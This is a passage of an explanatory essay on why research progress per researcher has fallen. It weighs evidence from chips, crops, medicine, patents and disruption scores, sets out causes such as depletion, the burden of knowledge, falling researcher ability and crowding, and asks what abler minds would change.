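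A fixed number of university posts can produce this result. Suppose 1,000 academics hold posts and each writes two papers a year, for a total of 2,000. Fifty newcomers who each write four papers a year then replace fifty of them, who stop publishing. The total rises only by the difference between the newcomers' 200 papers and the 100 that the people they replaced would have written, which is 5 per cent. If universities had created fifty new posts instead, the total would have risen by 200. Attention and space in leading journals may be limited in the same way.

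### From one scientist to a whole field

Both groups of émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, so their abilities alone cannot explain why the results differ. Companies could hire more chemists when new fields opened up, and the patent office does not limit how many patents it grants, but university mathematics had much less room to grow. The economists also measured different things. Moser and her colleagues looked for growth in particular fields, while Borjas and Doran also looked for growth in the subject as a whole.

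Newcomers entered a field both when a leading chemist arrived and when a leading life scientist died, but for different reasons. The chemists introduced Americans to research they had not been doing. The life scientists had already published most of their ideas, so anyone could go on using that work after their deaths, and newcomers no longer faced the prospect of competing with them. Their close collaborators, however, lost the ideas these scientists would have had next.

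None of these studies counts discoveries worldwide, so they do not give an elasticity for science as a whole. They do show which individual advantages are least likely to become gains for a whole field. Among gifted children, higher test scores predicted tenure at leading American universities, but if every applicant became more able, those universities would still have the same number of posts. The number of patents and papers is less limited, but some of the extra ones would report discoveries that a rival was about to make.

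When abler researchers compete to solve the same problems, their individual gains therefore add only partly to the field's total discoveries. More of the gain carries over when ability lets people solve problems that nobody else could, or give their collaborators ideas to work on. If everyone in a field became twice as productive, the field would probably make fewer than twice as many discoveries, unless the number of problems within their reach also grew.

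## More researchers and falling progress per researcher

Governments and companies have doubled the number of researchers several times over the past century, so we can look at what whole fields gained. One of the earliest estimates, in Price's *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), was pessimistic. Price estimated that the number of scientists grows as the square of the number of first-rate ones, and that spending grows as the square of the number of scientists. To get twice as many first-rate scientists, a country would need four times as many scientists and sixteen times the money. The elasticity of first-rate science with respect to spending would then be one quarter. The first relationship has the same form as Price's square-root law, which describes how few scientists write most of the papers. That law exaggerates concentration in large fields, so sixteen is probably too high.

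The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that returns fall faster the more important the findings are. In his scheme, routine findings grow in proportion to the total, important ones as its square root and very important ones as its fourth root. Doubling the total brings 41 per cent more important findings and 19 per cent more very important ones. First-rate findings grow only with the logarithm of the total, so each doubling adds the same number. If going from 1,000 findings to 2,000 brings three first-rate ones, going from one million to two million also brings three. A steady supply of first-rate findings would therefore require effort to grow by a constant percentage every year, as a steady supply of records does in Kortum's model of search.

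Rescher's law is hard to test because someone has to decide which findings are first-rate. Historians who list the great discoveries of each decade may choose about the same number every time. Their list would then grow at a steady rate even if science were speeding up or slowing down.

### Papers and patents

The number of ordinary papers has grown about as fast as the number of scientists. In *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (2016), Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière followed more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Later scientists put their names on more papers, but they also had more co-authors. After dividing each paper among its authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen in most countries and disciplines. If output per scientist stays about the same, the elasticity of papers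 with respect to scientists is close to 1.

A researcher's output rises less than proportionally with funding and group size. Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie, in *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), compared the grants of Canadian university researchers with their papers and citations over four years. Researchers with larger grants published somewhat more, but less per dollar. In *Research Groups* (2015), a study of 398 heads of British life science groups, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker found that doubling the size of a group less than doubled its papers. They calculated that the same money would produce more papers if it funded additional small groups instead of enlarging existing ones, unless a junior researcher cost less than a fifth as much as a group leader.

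*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a company's patents change when its own research spending changes. The estimated elasticity rose from 0.26 in 1977 to 0.48 in 2016, which means that doubling a company's research budget would bring 20 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 39 per cent more at the end.

The results for scientists and for budgets are compatible, because a larger grant pays for assistants and equipment but leaves one person choosing the problems, while another scientist brings another set of ideas. None of these counts measures how far a field has advanced, since a field can publish twice as many papers without advancing any faster if each paper contributes half as much.

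### Counting researchers by what they cost

Bloom and colleagues tried to measure progress itself. They define research productivity as a field's percentage growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers, again calculated as research spending divided by graduates' earnings. This count adjusts for ability as far as pay reflects it. They point out that if companies hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to the count. Falling research productivity should therefore not simply mean that companies have had to hire weaker researchers.

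The earnings figures may also make the number of effective researchers appear to grow too fast. Far more people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less able than before. Graduates' average earnings would then have risen more slowly than the pay of someone of constant ability. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculations with two other series. With one percentage point a year added to the growth of graduate earnings, research productivity in the American economy fell by 4.1 per cent a year. With national income per person instead of earnings, it fell by 4.4 per cent. The 2017 working paper gives a fall of 5.3 per cent, so research productivity still declines, but the rate depends on the wage series used.

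### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research this took by adding up the relevant spending of 30 chip makers and 11 manufacturers of chip-making equipment. By 2014 the industry had 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. The transistor count was still growing by about 35 per cent a year, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

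The measured fall in research productivity depends on which spending is counted. Companies such as IBM and Samsung make many products besides chips, and even Intel moved into other work. Semiconductors accounted for 75 per cent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent by 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned chips. If they adjust every company's spending in this way, productivity falls by a factor of 8. If they instead include all the spending of specialist chip makers but give less weight to conglomerates, it falls by a factor of 26.

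For Intel alone the factor is 347. The blog Nintil suggests that some companies may have become worse at finding ideas. But because Intel was a young company that did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's chip research in 1971, much of the increase in its spending came from the company's growth. The figures for the whole industry are a better guide, and they fall by at least a factor of 8 by every measure.

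The idea production function can turn this history into an estimate of how quickly progress gets harder. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication, so λ is 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c · S · A^(φ−1)

Growth per researcher is then c · A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises if φ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues write β for 1 − φ. When the level of technology rises by 1 per cent, research productivity falls by about β per cent. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while the transistor count rose by 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2, and φ is 0.8. Each time the transistor count doubles, research productivity falls to 2^(−0.2), or 87 per cent, of its previous level. Achieving the next doubling in the same time then takes 15 per cent more researchers. Over the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, the number of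 researchers needed rises by a factor of about 18.

### How quickly difficulty grows in different fields

The working paper repeats the calculation for other fields. The last column below, calculated from β, gives the factor by which a field would have to multiply its researchers to keep the same percentage growth rate after its level had doubled.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | Researchers needed after a doubling |
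|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| American economy, by total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 79 times |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 111 times |
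| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times |

Between 1969 and 2009 the effective number of researchers breeding corn rose 23-fold, while the growth rate of yields fell by more than half. The crop figures count only research on better seeds, but yields also depend on pesticides and other crop protection. When Bloom and colleagues include research on these, β falls to 4.5 for corn, 3.8 for soybeans and 3.7 for wheat. For cotton it becomes negative, at −0.9, because research productivity rose by 1.3 per cent a year. Cotton is therefore an exception to the general pattern, though only when this wider research is counted.

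Chips have the lowest β in the table, although their research productivity fell faster than that of the whole economy. Demand for better chips grew so fast that chip makers expanded research very quickly. As a result, the technology doubled many times, and each doubling made the next only slightly harder. Corn yields rose far less for a comparable increase in research effort, and that smaller advance made further growth much harder.

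β also depends on the unit of measurement, as φ does, but time allows a fairer comparison. Suppose that a field's research effort grows just fast enough to keep its growth rate steady. In the equation, if the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at its former rate, the field eventually gets ahead by the time that effort would have taken to double anyway. That is about ten years for chips and 13 for the American economy. Ten extra years of Moore's law means 32 times as many transistors. For the economy, 13 years of progress means productivity about 23 per cent higher, or a little over 30 per cent higher with the other two wage series. The same doubling of effort therefore has a far more than proportional effect on the transistor count and a far less than proportional effect on economic productivity.

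### More medical research for each year of life

Medicine requires a different measure of output. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, rather than by a steady percentage. Bloom and colleagues therefore count the years of life saved as fewer people die of a disease. Since spending on single diseases is hard to trace, they measure research effort by the number of scientific publications on each disease, counting either all of them or only those that report clinical trials. Other studies often treat publications as an output of research, but publications can roughly measure effort if their number rises in line with the number of scientists.

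Between 1975 and 2006, the number of publications on cancer rose by a factor of 3.5, and the number on cancer trials rose by a factor of 14. Years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2, but years saved per trial publication fell by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011, years saved fell by a factor of 5.3 per publication and 25 per trial publication. The measured decline therefore depends heavily on whether we count all publications or only those on trials.

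Research productivity sometimes rose during the overall decline. In cancer research, it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The number of new drugs approved per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that the total fall by 2014 was a factor of 5. A field can evidently become easier for a decade or so, and an estimate based only on the first and last years would miss this.

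### Percentages or absolute steps

Bloom and colleagues count chip progress in percentages and medical progress in years of life. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that whether research productivity fell depends on this choice. If we instead count transistors added per year, chip progress was 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so productivity per researcher rose by a factor of 64,197. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asks why the economists' specification should be the benchmark.

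Both results fit the same equation. With φ at 0.8, earlier progress helps researchers add more transistors, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain the same percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues are therefore right that chip research did not become harder in every sense. A fixed number of extra transistors became much easier to get, but percentage growth is what matters to someone who needs twice the computing power for each new generation of software.

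The choice of unit matters less for the American economy and for corn, where progress per researcher fell a lot even in absolute terms. Productivity in the American economy roughly tripled over the period, so counting absolute gains instead of percentages reduces the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to about 14-fold. Corn yields roughly doubled, so the fall for seed research drops from 52-fold to about 26-fold.

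The evidence for falling research productivity is weakest in medicine. Guzey and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured progress in life expectancy by the years added, because it had risen in a straight line, but measured progress in crop yields by percentage growth, although yields had also risen roughly in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues also argue that adding another year of life may require more ideas when people already live longer, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. If the number of ideas needed grows exponentially with life expectancy, medical research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

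Guzey and colleagues also object that choosing a unit in which past progress was steady guarantees the result. If output is constant by definition, output per researcher must fall whenever there are more researchers. This is a fair criticism of calling the result a discovery about ideas. But nobody could have known from the definition that many more researchers would not make chips, crops or the economy improve any faster in percentage terms.

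### Do new fields make up for old ones?

Progress could slow within each technology without slowing overall. Guzey and colleagues note that someone doing a similar study one or two hundred years ago would have looked at mechanical gears or electromechanical relays, and could not have foreseen the transistor. Bloom himself said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the open question is whether enough new ones appear. The case studies of chips and crops cannot show whether enough do.

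Companies can move into new fields, so their records are more informative. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded American companies, taking growth in sales, employment or market value as a sign of new ideas. Across 469 companies they could follow over three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose in only 12 per cent of these companies and stayed roughly constant in 4 per cent.

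Factors other than discovery could contribute to this decline. Young companies often grow fast and slow down once they are large, however good their ideas. The sample also leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank, because Bloom and colleagues reason that innovation does not cause negative growth. When they included these cases and counted the growth as 1 per cent a year, the factor fell from 9.2 to 7.9, or to 6.0 when they also trimmed the fastest-growing companies. The decline remains after these changes, but the sample still leaves out companies that never joined the stock market.

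Across the whole American economy, which includes every new field, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen 41-fold. At that rate of decline, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

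Guzey and colleagues reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation, but ordinary errors in it cannot explain the whole gap, because growth would now be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s if research productivity had stayed constant. Errors in counting researchers may matter more. The spending figures include films, music and books, and they probably miss some early inventors who had no formal research budget, which would make research effort appear to grow too fast. Yet Bloom and colleagues find a similar rise in their appendix when they count full-time American researchers instead of spending, and broader counts that include other rich countries, China and Russia imply a comparable or larger decline in research productivity.

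Even given the aggregate data, research on new kinds of product could still be as productive as ever. Almost all the additional researchers may have gone into improving existing products, while the number inventing new kinds stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely, because no growth model they know of explains why that number would stay the same as the population grew.

### Has growth become harder, or invention?

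Research can lead to growth only if researchers have ideas and companies then put them to use. Bloom and colleagues measure these two steps together by comparing the number of researchers with growth. Fort and colleagues tried to measure each step separately by linking census records of American companies to their patents from 1977 to 2021.

Fort and colleagues found no general decline in invention. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among companies listed on the stock market but rose among American companies as a whole. Earlier studies that used listed companies or manufacturers had left out a growing share of invention. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent. Fort and colleagues also checked whether companies produced fewer patents over time after accounting for their research effort. They found a statistically significant long-run decline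 in only two of 18 versions of this test.

Fort and colleagues next compared growth in a company's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker. The two were correlated throughout the period, most strongly in the later years. The decline was in growth that a company's own patents did not predict, especially after 2002. Changes in regulation or competition could be responsible. They add that companies may also be gaining less from one another's ideas.

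This evidence weakens the claim that ideas themselves have become harder to find, but patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Fort and colleagues use citations and breakthrough patents to adjust for quality, and separately measure effects common to all companies in each five-year period, such as changes in how the patent office approves patents. These steps only partly solve the problem. The researchers also acknowledge that companies may not patent the ideas most important for growth, and that these ideas may have become harder to find.

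The second step is also compatible with diminishing returns. A company with 100 patents needs ten more to increase its stock by 10 per cent, while a company with 1,000 needs 100 more. If a 10 per cent increase in patents always goes with the same growth in sales per worker, each additional patent contributes a smaller percentage gain as the stock grows. Steady growth would then require more new patents each year.

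Fort and colleagues' elasticities are all well below 1, so even if invention has become no harder since 1977, a company that doubles its research budget can expect far fewer than twice as many patents. Because these estimates follow the same company over time, they are better evidence of what extra research effort brings than a national trend is. They are still not causal, because a promising new technology may lead a company both to spend more and to patent more.

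### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Another argument for declining progress concerns the kind of research scientists publish. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), measured whether new work replaces earlier work or builds on it. For each paper, they looked at everything published in the next five years that cites the paper or any of its references. A later paper counts as 1 if it cites only the original paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The paper's disruption score is the average of these values. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because many later papers cited it without citing its references.

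Across 45 million papers, the average disruption score fell between 1945 and 2010 by 92 per cent in the social sciences and by 100 per cent in the physical sciences. Among 3.9 million patents, it fell between 1980 and 2010 by 79 to 92 per cent, depending on the field. But even if the study is taken at face value, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed about the same while their share of the total fell, much as Rescher would have expected.

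A fault in the data produces much of this trend. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot count later papers as citing them, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues found in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such records were much more common in earlier years. Most of the original documents had references that the databases failed to record. Park, Leahey and Funk included these records in their averages, but a plotting error left them out of the graphs that would have revealed them.

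A few missing reference lists can greatly distort the average score. Suppose that properly recorded papers always average 0.01, while papers recorded without references score 1. If 40 per cent of early records lack references, the average for all papers is 0.41. If that share later falls to 5 per cent, the average drops to 0.06, a fall of 85 per cent even though science has not changed. Holst and colleagues found that even random citations reproduced the decline when the faulty records stayed in the data.

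Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing records without references. But Alexander Petersen and colleagues have pointed out that reference lists have also grown longer. A later paper is more likely to share at least one reference with a paper that has 50 references than with one that has ten, and this lowers the score regardless of what the papers contain. There may still be a real decline, but the original figures greatly exaggerate it. They are much weaker evidence of slowing progress than the figures for chips and crops, which measure output that engineers and farmers can count.

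### Why a trend does not measure the return to extra effort

The most secure finding is that research effort has grown enormously in many fields, but percentage growth has not accelerated to match. Bloom and colleagues interpret this as ideas becoming harder to find. This does not mean that doubling the number of researchers today would achieve little.

Because chips have improved steadily, their history gives only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at once. Values of 0.5 and 0.1 fit the history equally well, but with them the same doubling raises the rate by only 41 per cent. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more if effort doubles in a single year than if it grows gradually, so even an estimate of λ from long-run data might be wrong for a sudden expansion.

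The trend might also have little to do with how much researchers contribute. If most chip progress had come from discoveries in other industries, and the extra chip researchers had contributed nothing, output per researcher would have fallen in the same way. Fort and colleagues make a related criticism of β. Economists calculate it from observed growth rates by assuming the equation is right. They can always make the equation fit by choosing a different β for each field or period, so a good fit does not test the equation.

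The pace of progress that companies aim for can also affect how many researchers they hire. Chip makers treated the doubling of transistor density as a target and spent what they thought they needed to meet it. When the next doubling looked harder, they had reason to hire more researchers. Their records show the cost of staying on schedule, but not how far ahead of schedule they would have been with twice the staff. To measure that, economists need cases in which research effort changed for reasons unrelated to how promising or difficult the work was, such as grants that some companies narrowly won and others narrowly lost.

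The spending records cannot show what greater ability would bring either, because a researcher on double the salary simply counts as two.

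## Why progress per researcher falls, and what each cause implies for abler minds

Suppose a field has ten times as many researchers as it had fifty years ago but advances no faster. The remaining discoveries may be harder, or new researchers may have more to learn before they can contribute. The field may also have recruited less able people as it grew, or become so crowded that researchers spend most of their time keeping up with each other. Any of these would produce the same decline in progress per researcher, but they imply different things about what would happen if researchers became much more able.

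### Easy findings come first

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* says the most widely endorsed explanation for weak productivity growth is that easy discoveries have been used up, though the article disputes this. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) shows how using up easy discoveries could slow progress. It compares discovery to completing a set of cards by buying them one at a time, unseen. The more cards collectors have, the more often they get a duplicate.

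If the naturalist cataloguing beetles alone on an island has 1,000 equally common species to find, the first 500 will take about 693 catches, the next 250 will take about 693 more, and so will the next 125. The last ones will take even longer if some species are rarer than others.

In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009), Samuel Arbesman looked for this pattern in the discovery of asteroids, mammals and chemical elements. He assumed that large asteroids, large mammals and light elements are the easiest to find, and fitted a curve to how the average ease of discovery changed over time.

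| Finds | Period | Measure of ease | Time for the measure to halve | Share of variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1802–2008 | Diameter | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammals | 1760–2003 | Weight | 27 years | 31% |
| Elements | 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 93 years | 35% |

The evidence is strong for asteroids and weak for the other two. Atomic weight is a particularly rough guide to how hard an element is to discover. Helium is the second-lightest element, but nobody isolated it on Earth until 1895, because it hardly reacts with anything.

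Even for asteroids, discovery can speed up as the finds get smaller. Astronomers knew fewer than 500 asteroids in 1900 and know more than a million today, because cameras and telescopes improved faster than the remaining asteroids got fainter. Measured by mass, though, discovery has almost stopped, since three asteroids found by 1807 contain more than half the belt's mass.

The main objection to the depletion argument is that new instruments and theories make new discoveries possible. In 1807 and 1808 the chemist Humphry Davy used electric batteries to isolate six metals for the first time, including sodium and calcium. *Big and Small* (2010) recounts Price's view that when a field's growth reaches a ceiling, the field may die out, or a change in technology may restart its growth. Refining an existing technique eventually stops helping, so continued growth depends on new ones. *Big and Small*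 also points out that the fields active today are the ones that kept growing. Anyone who studies only active fields will therefore overestimate how often new techniques arrive in time.

Progress can take a very long time to recover after it stalls. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* notes that it has recovered before, but in its example, Europe took more than a thousand years after the fall of the western Roman Empire to surpass Roman technology for feeding large cities. Figures for the American economy since the 1930s show progress per researcher falling, even though they include every new field that opened in that time.

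If depletion is the main cause, the effect of abler researchers depends on whether they only search faster or also find new places to search. Suppose the naturalist makes 693 catches per decade, and so finds 500 species in the first decade and 250 in the second. A naturalist who works twice as fast finds 750 in the first decade but only 188 in the second, because few are left. Ability that only speeds up the search brings discoveries forward without adding to the total. But an abler naturalist who thinks of searching the treetops may find another thousand species. If a field's researchers became much abler, there would therefore be a burst of discoveries, which would last only if some of those discoveries made new kinds of discovery possible.

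### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function) called this the burden of knowledge. In his 2009 model, people respond by training longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists then need colleagues who know what they don't.

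Jones tested the model on the records of American inventors. Over time, inventors became older at their first patent, switched fields less often and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields that build on more earlier knowledge were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were hardly any older at their first patent than inventors in other fields. People in these fields therefore seem to cope by specialising rather than by studying longer.

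Starting research late may reduce a scientist's contribution by more than the lost years alone would. *Publish or Perish* (2023), an analysis of 5.6 million biomedical articles, reports that the quality of scientists' work declines throughout their careers. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing longer. If the decline is due to age, longer training uses up some of a scientist's best years, but if it is due to time spent in research, a late start only postpones it.

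Jones's evidence has other possible explanations. Scientists may start later because they wait longer for a permanent post, and teams may grow because experiments need expensive equipment or because long-distance collaboration has become easier. The amount to learn also grows more slowly than the amount known, because a good theory replaces many separate facts and students can skip discarded theories, such as Earth-centred astronomy. The burden of knowledge is probably real, but later starts and larger teams don't show how much of the fall in progress per researcher it explains.

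A mind that learns faster would spend less of its career in training. Suppose training begins at 18 and takes 12 years, and researchers retire at 65. An ordinary researcher has 35 years for research. Someone who learns twice as fast starts research at 24 and has 41 years, or 17 per cent more. If there were twice as much to learn, the ordinary researcher would start at 42 and have 23 years, while the fast learner would have 35, or 52 per cent more. The advantage of learning quickly therefore increases as knowledge grows.

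Differences of this size already exist among people, as the summer courses for mathematically gifted children showed. Fast learners could also train for the full 12 years and master two specialities instead of one. The second speciality may be worth more than six extra years, because they could notice connections that two specialists would find only by explaining their subjects to each other. But a student who learns in half the time may still have to wait for a degree course to end or a job to come up.

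If this is the main cause, a large improvement in researchers' ability would help a field more now than the same improvement would have a century ago. The field would have younger researchers, smaller teams and more people who understood several specialities.

### Falling average ability

Progress per researcher can also fall if the people best suited to research go into it first, because each expansion then brings in people who are less suited. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates the size of this effect in the United States, where the share of the workforce employed in research has tripled since the 1960s.

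In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to work in research or in another graduate job, based on pay and how much they like the work. "Ability" means how much useful work someone supplies, so at a given rate of pay a researcher with twice the ability earns twice as much. Ability in this sense is not an IQ score, and nobody can observe it directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings.

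Researchers' pay has become much more unequal since 1960, as it would if the profession had once admitted only very able people and now included a wider range of ability. People who left research between 2010 and 2015 had also been earning about 5 per cent less than those who stayed, after adjusting for sex and ethnicity. This suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher.

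The 2024 draft estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The 2026 appendix by Ekerdt and Wu puts the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021. For 1970 to 2021, the baseline estimate is 37.6 per cent. It drops to 31.7 per cent if the model attributes differences in pay and research employment between immigrants and other workers entirely to ability. The main cause of the fall is the growth of college education. A smaller share of graduates now go into research than in 1960, which on its own would have slightly raised researchers' average ability.

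If these estimates are right, counts of researchers greatly overstate how much research effort has grown. Effort is the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability, so if the number rises sixfold while average ability halves, effort only triples. Economists who count people would then overestimate how much progress per unit of effort has fallen.

The error also affects forecasts. If the number of researchers grows by 2.6 per cent a year while their average ability falls by 1.2 per cent, effort grows by 1.4 per cent. The return to research, λ/(1−φ), is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so using effort instead of the number of researchers makes the estimated return 1.86 times as high. In a 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu find almost the same factor, 1.85, which adds half a percentage point to a standard model's forecast of long-run annual income growth.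 In their model, average ability stops falling when the share of people in research stops rising.

Bloom and colleagues use pay to adjust their count of researchers for ability. But Ekerdt and Wu's unadjusted count has risen about as fast since 1960, so the adjustment may have removed little of the effect of ability.

Other evidence also suggests that average ability has fallen. Two American surveys, which began in 1979 and 1997, include scores on a military aptitude test. Scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded the number of places. This is probably the clearest evidence, because the study measures ability directly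 and the government caused the expansion.

Patents show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Inventors who got their first US patent in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the later inventors may simply have been less experienced. The burden of knowledge might also have reduced how much inventors gain from experience.

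The size of the estimated fall is more doubtful than its direction. The study has passed peer review and is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, but its estimate depends heavily on the growing inequality of pay. If employers now pay more for the same difference in skill, pay would become more unequal even if researchers were as able as before, and the model would wrongly show a fall in average ability. Ekerdt and Wu found a similar increase in inequality among researchers under 35, so the ageing of the profession does not explain it, but a general change in how employers reward skill still could.

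If falling ability were the only cause, abler researchers could largely reverse the fall in progress per researcher. By the largest estimate, average ability has fallen to 47 per cent of its 1960 level, so doubling it would almost restore that level, with many more researchers than in 1960. Research effort would double, and discoveries would be no harder to make. This calculation assumes that one researcher with twice the ability is equal to two ordinary ones. If some problems need one very able person, the fall in average ability matters less for those problems, because many of the ablest people would have become researchers anyway.

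### Crowded fields

Large fields may also advance slowly because their members can't keep up with one another's work. In a 2021 study of citations among 90 million papers, Johan Chu and James Evans found that the most cited papers keep their places for longer in large fields and that new papers rarely join them. They suggest that readers faced with too many papers stick to well-known ones. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) report in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* that Chu and Evans also found slower progress per researcher in larger fields, even among fields of equal maturity. This helps to separate crowding from depletion, because equally mature fields should have used up their easy findings to a similar degree.

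The evidence still depends on citations, and a field's leading papers may stay the same because they are correct and useful. Simkin's work on misprints also suggests that scientists copy many of their references from other papers. Such copying would concentrate a larger field's citations on famous papers even if the field were advancing quickly.

Nunn and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a larger community can make less progress per person even if discoveries never get harder. In the model, each researcher has reached some level of knowledge and acts once per unit of time on average. Researchers at the highest level use their turn to advance one level. Everyone else uses it to catch up with the leaders.

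When someone makes an advance, that person is briefly alone at the front. Each action by anyone else then brings one more person to the front, until somebody who is already there acts again and makes the next advance. With n people at the front, the chance that the next action is an advance is n/N. The calculation is the same as for the number of people who must enter a room before two share a birthday, and the answer grows with the square root of N. On average, there are about √(πN/2) actions between one advance and the next. Since N actions happen per unit of time, the front moves at a speed of about

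√(2N/π)

With 10,000 researchers, an advance comes after about 125 actions, and the community makes 80 advances per unit of time. With 20,000 researchers it takes about 177 actions, but actions come twice as often, so there are 113 advances. Doubling the number of researchers therefore speeds up progress by 41 per cent, the same as a λ of 0.5. The share of actions that are advances falls from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent, and all the others are catching up. (Nunn and colleagues print a formula for this share that is 1.41 times too high to match their own formula for speed.)

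This is the best case, since everyone knows who is ahead. In another version, researchers don't know how much anyone knows. They spend a fixed share of their turns trying to advance and the rest learning from a colleague chosen at random, who may know less than they do. Even with the best division of time, the formula limits speed to 1.44 levels per unit of time, however many researchers there are. One person working alone, with no time spent learning from others, would manage 1. According to Nunn and colleagues, other arrangements of this kind can do no better than the fully informed community. They also find that the larger a community is, the more of its time it should spend on learning.

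The model's main weakness is that knowledge forms a single line, with only one next step at any moment. Real fields branch, as Nunn and colleagues acknowledge. If 20,000 researchers split into two groups of 10,000 working on unrelated problems, they would make 160 advances between them instead of 113. But the model also makes learning unrealistically easy, because a researcher can catch up in one turn however far behind they are. The model therefore shows why progress per researcher can fall when many people depend on the same latest results, but its square root is not a prediction for science as a whole.

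In this model, making researchers abler speeds up progress more than adding researchers does. If 10,000 researchers learned and innovated twice as fast, the front would make 160 advances per unit of time instead of 80. Progress would also double if each advance went two levels instead of one. If the researchers innovated twice as fast but caught up no faster, the front would make about 113 advances, no more than if their number doubled. Much abler researchers would therefore escape crowding to the extent that they understood each other's work faster as well as producing more of it. If they only wrote more papers, the reading problem that Chu and Evans describe would get worse.

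### More, faster and abler researchers compared

All four causes can act on a field at once, and a graph of progress per researcher cannot show how much each contributes. If the 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu is right, nearly half of the apparent growth in research effort comes from counting less able people as equals, and the other causes have to explain the rest. The table shows what each cause would imply if it acted alone.

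| Cause | More researchers | Faster researchers | Abler researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy findings come first | Discoveries come sooner, and then fewer are left. | Discoveries come sooner, and then fewer are left. | The gain lasts only if ability opens new ground. |
| Burden of knowledge | No relief, because each newcomer has as much to learn. | Training takes fewer years, and each career produces more research. | Those who learn faster start sooner or master more specialities, and so need fewer colleagues. |
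| Falling average ability | Effort grows more slowly than the number of people, because newcomers are less able. | Effort grows in proportion to speed. | Effort grows in proportion to ability. |
| Crowding, in the √N model | Twice as many people make progress at most about 41% faster. | Progress doubles if people both learn and innovate twice as fast. | Progress doubles if each advance is twice as large. |

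## When experiments, data or people limit progress

Making astronomers smarter does not give them more nights on a telescope they are waiting to use. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses this kind of shortage in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He starts from the economists' idea of a marginal return, the extra output from a little more of one input. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, extra pilots add almost nothing. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way. For any problem, he would ask how much faster people would solve it if they were smarter, and what would run short if intelligence were plentiful.

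### What can run short

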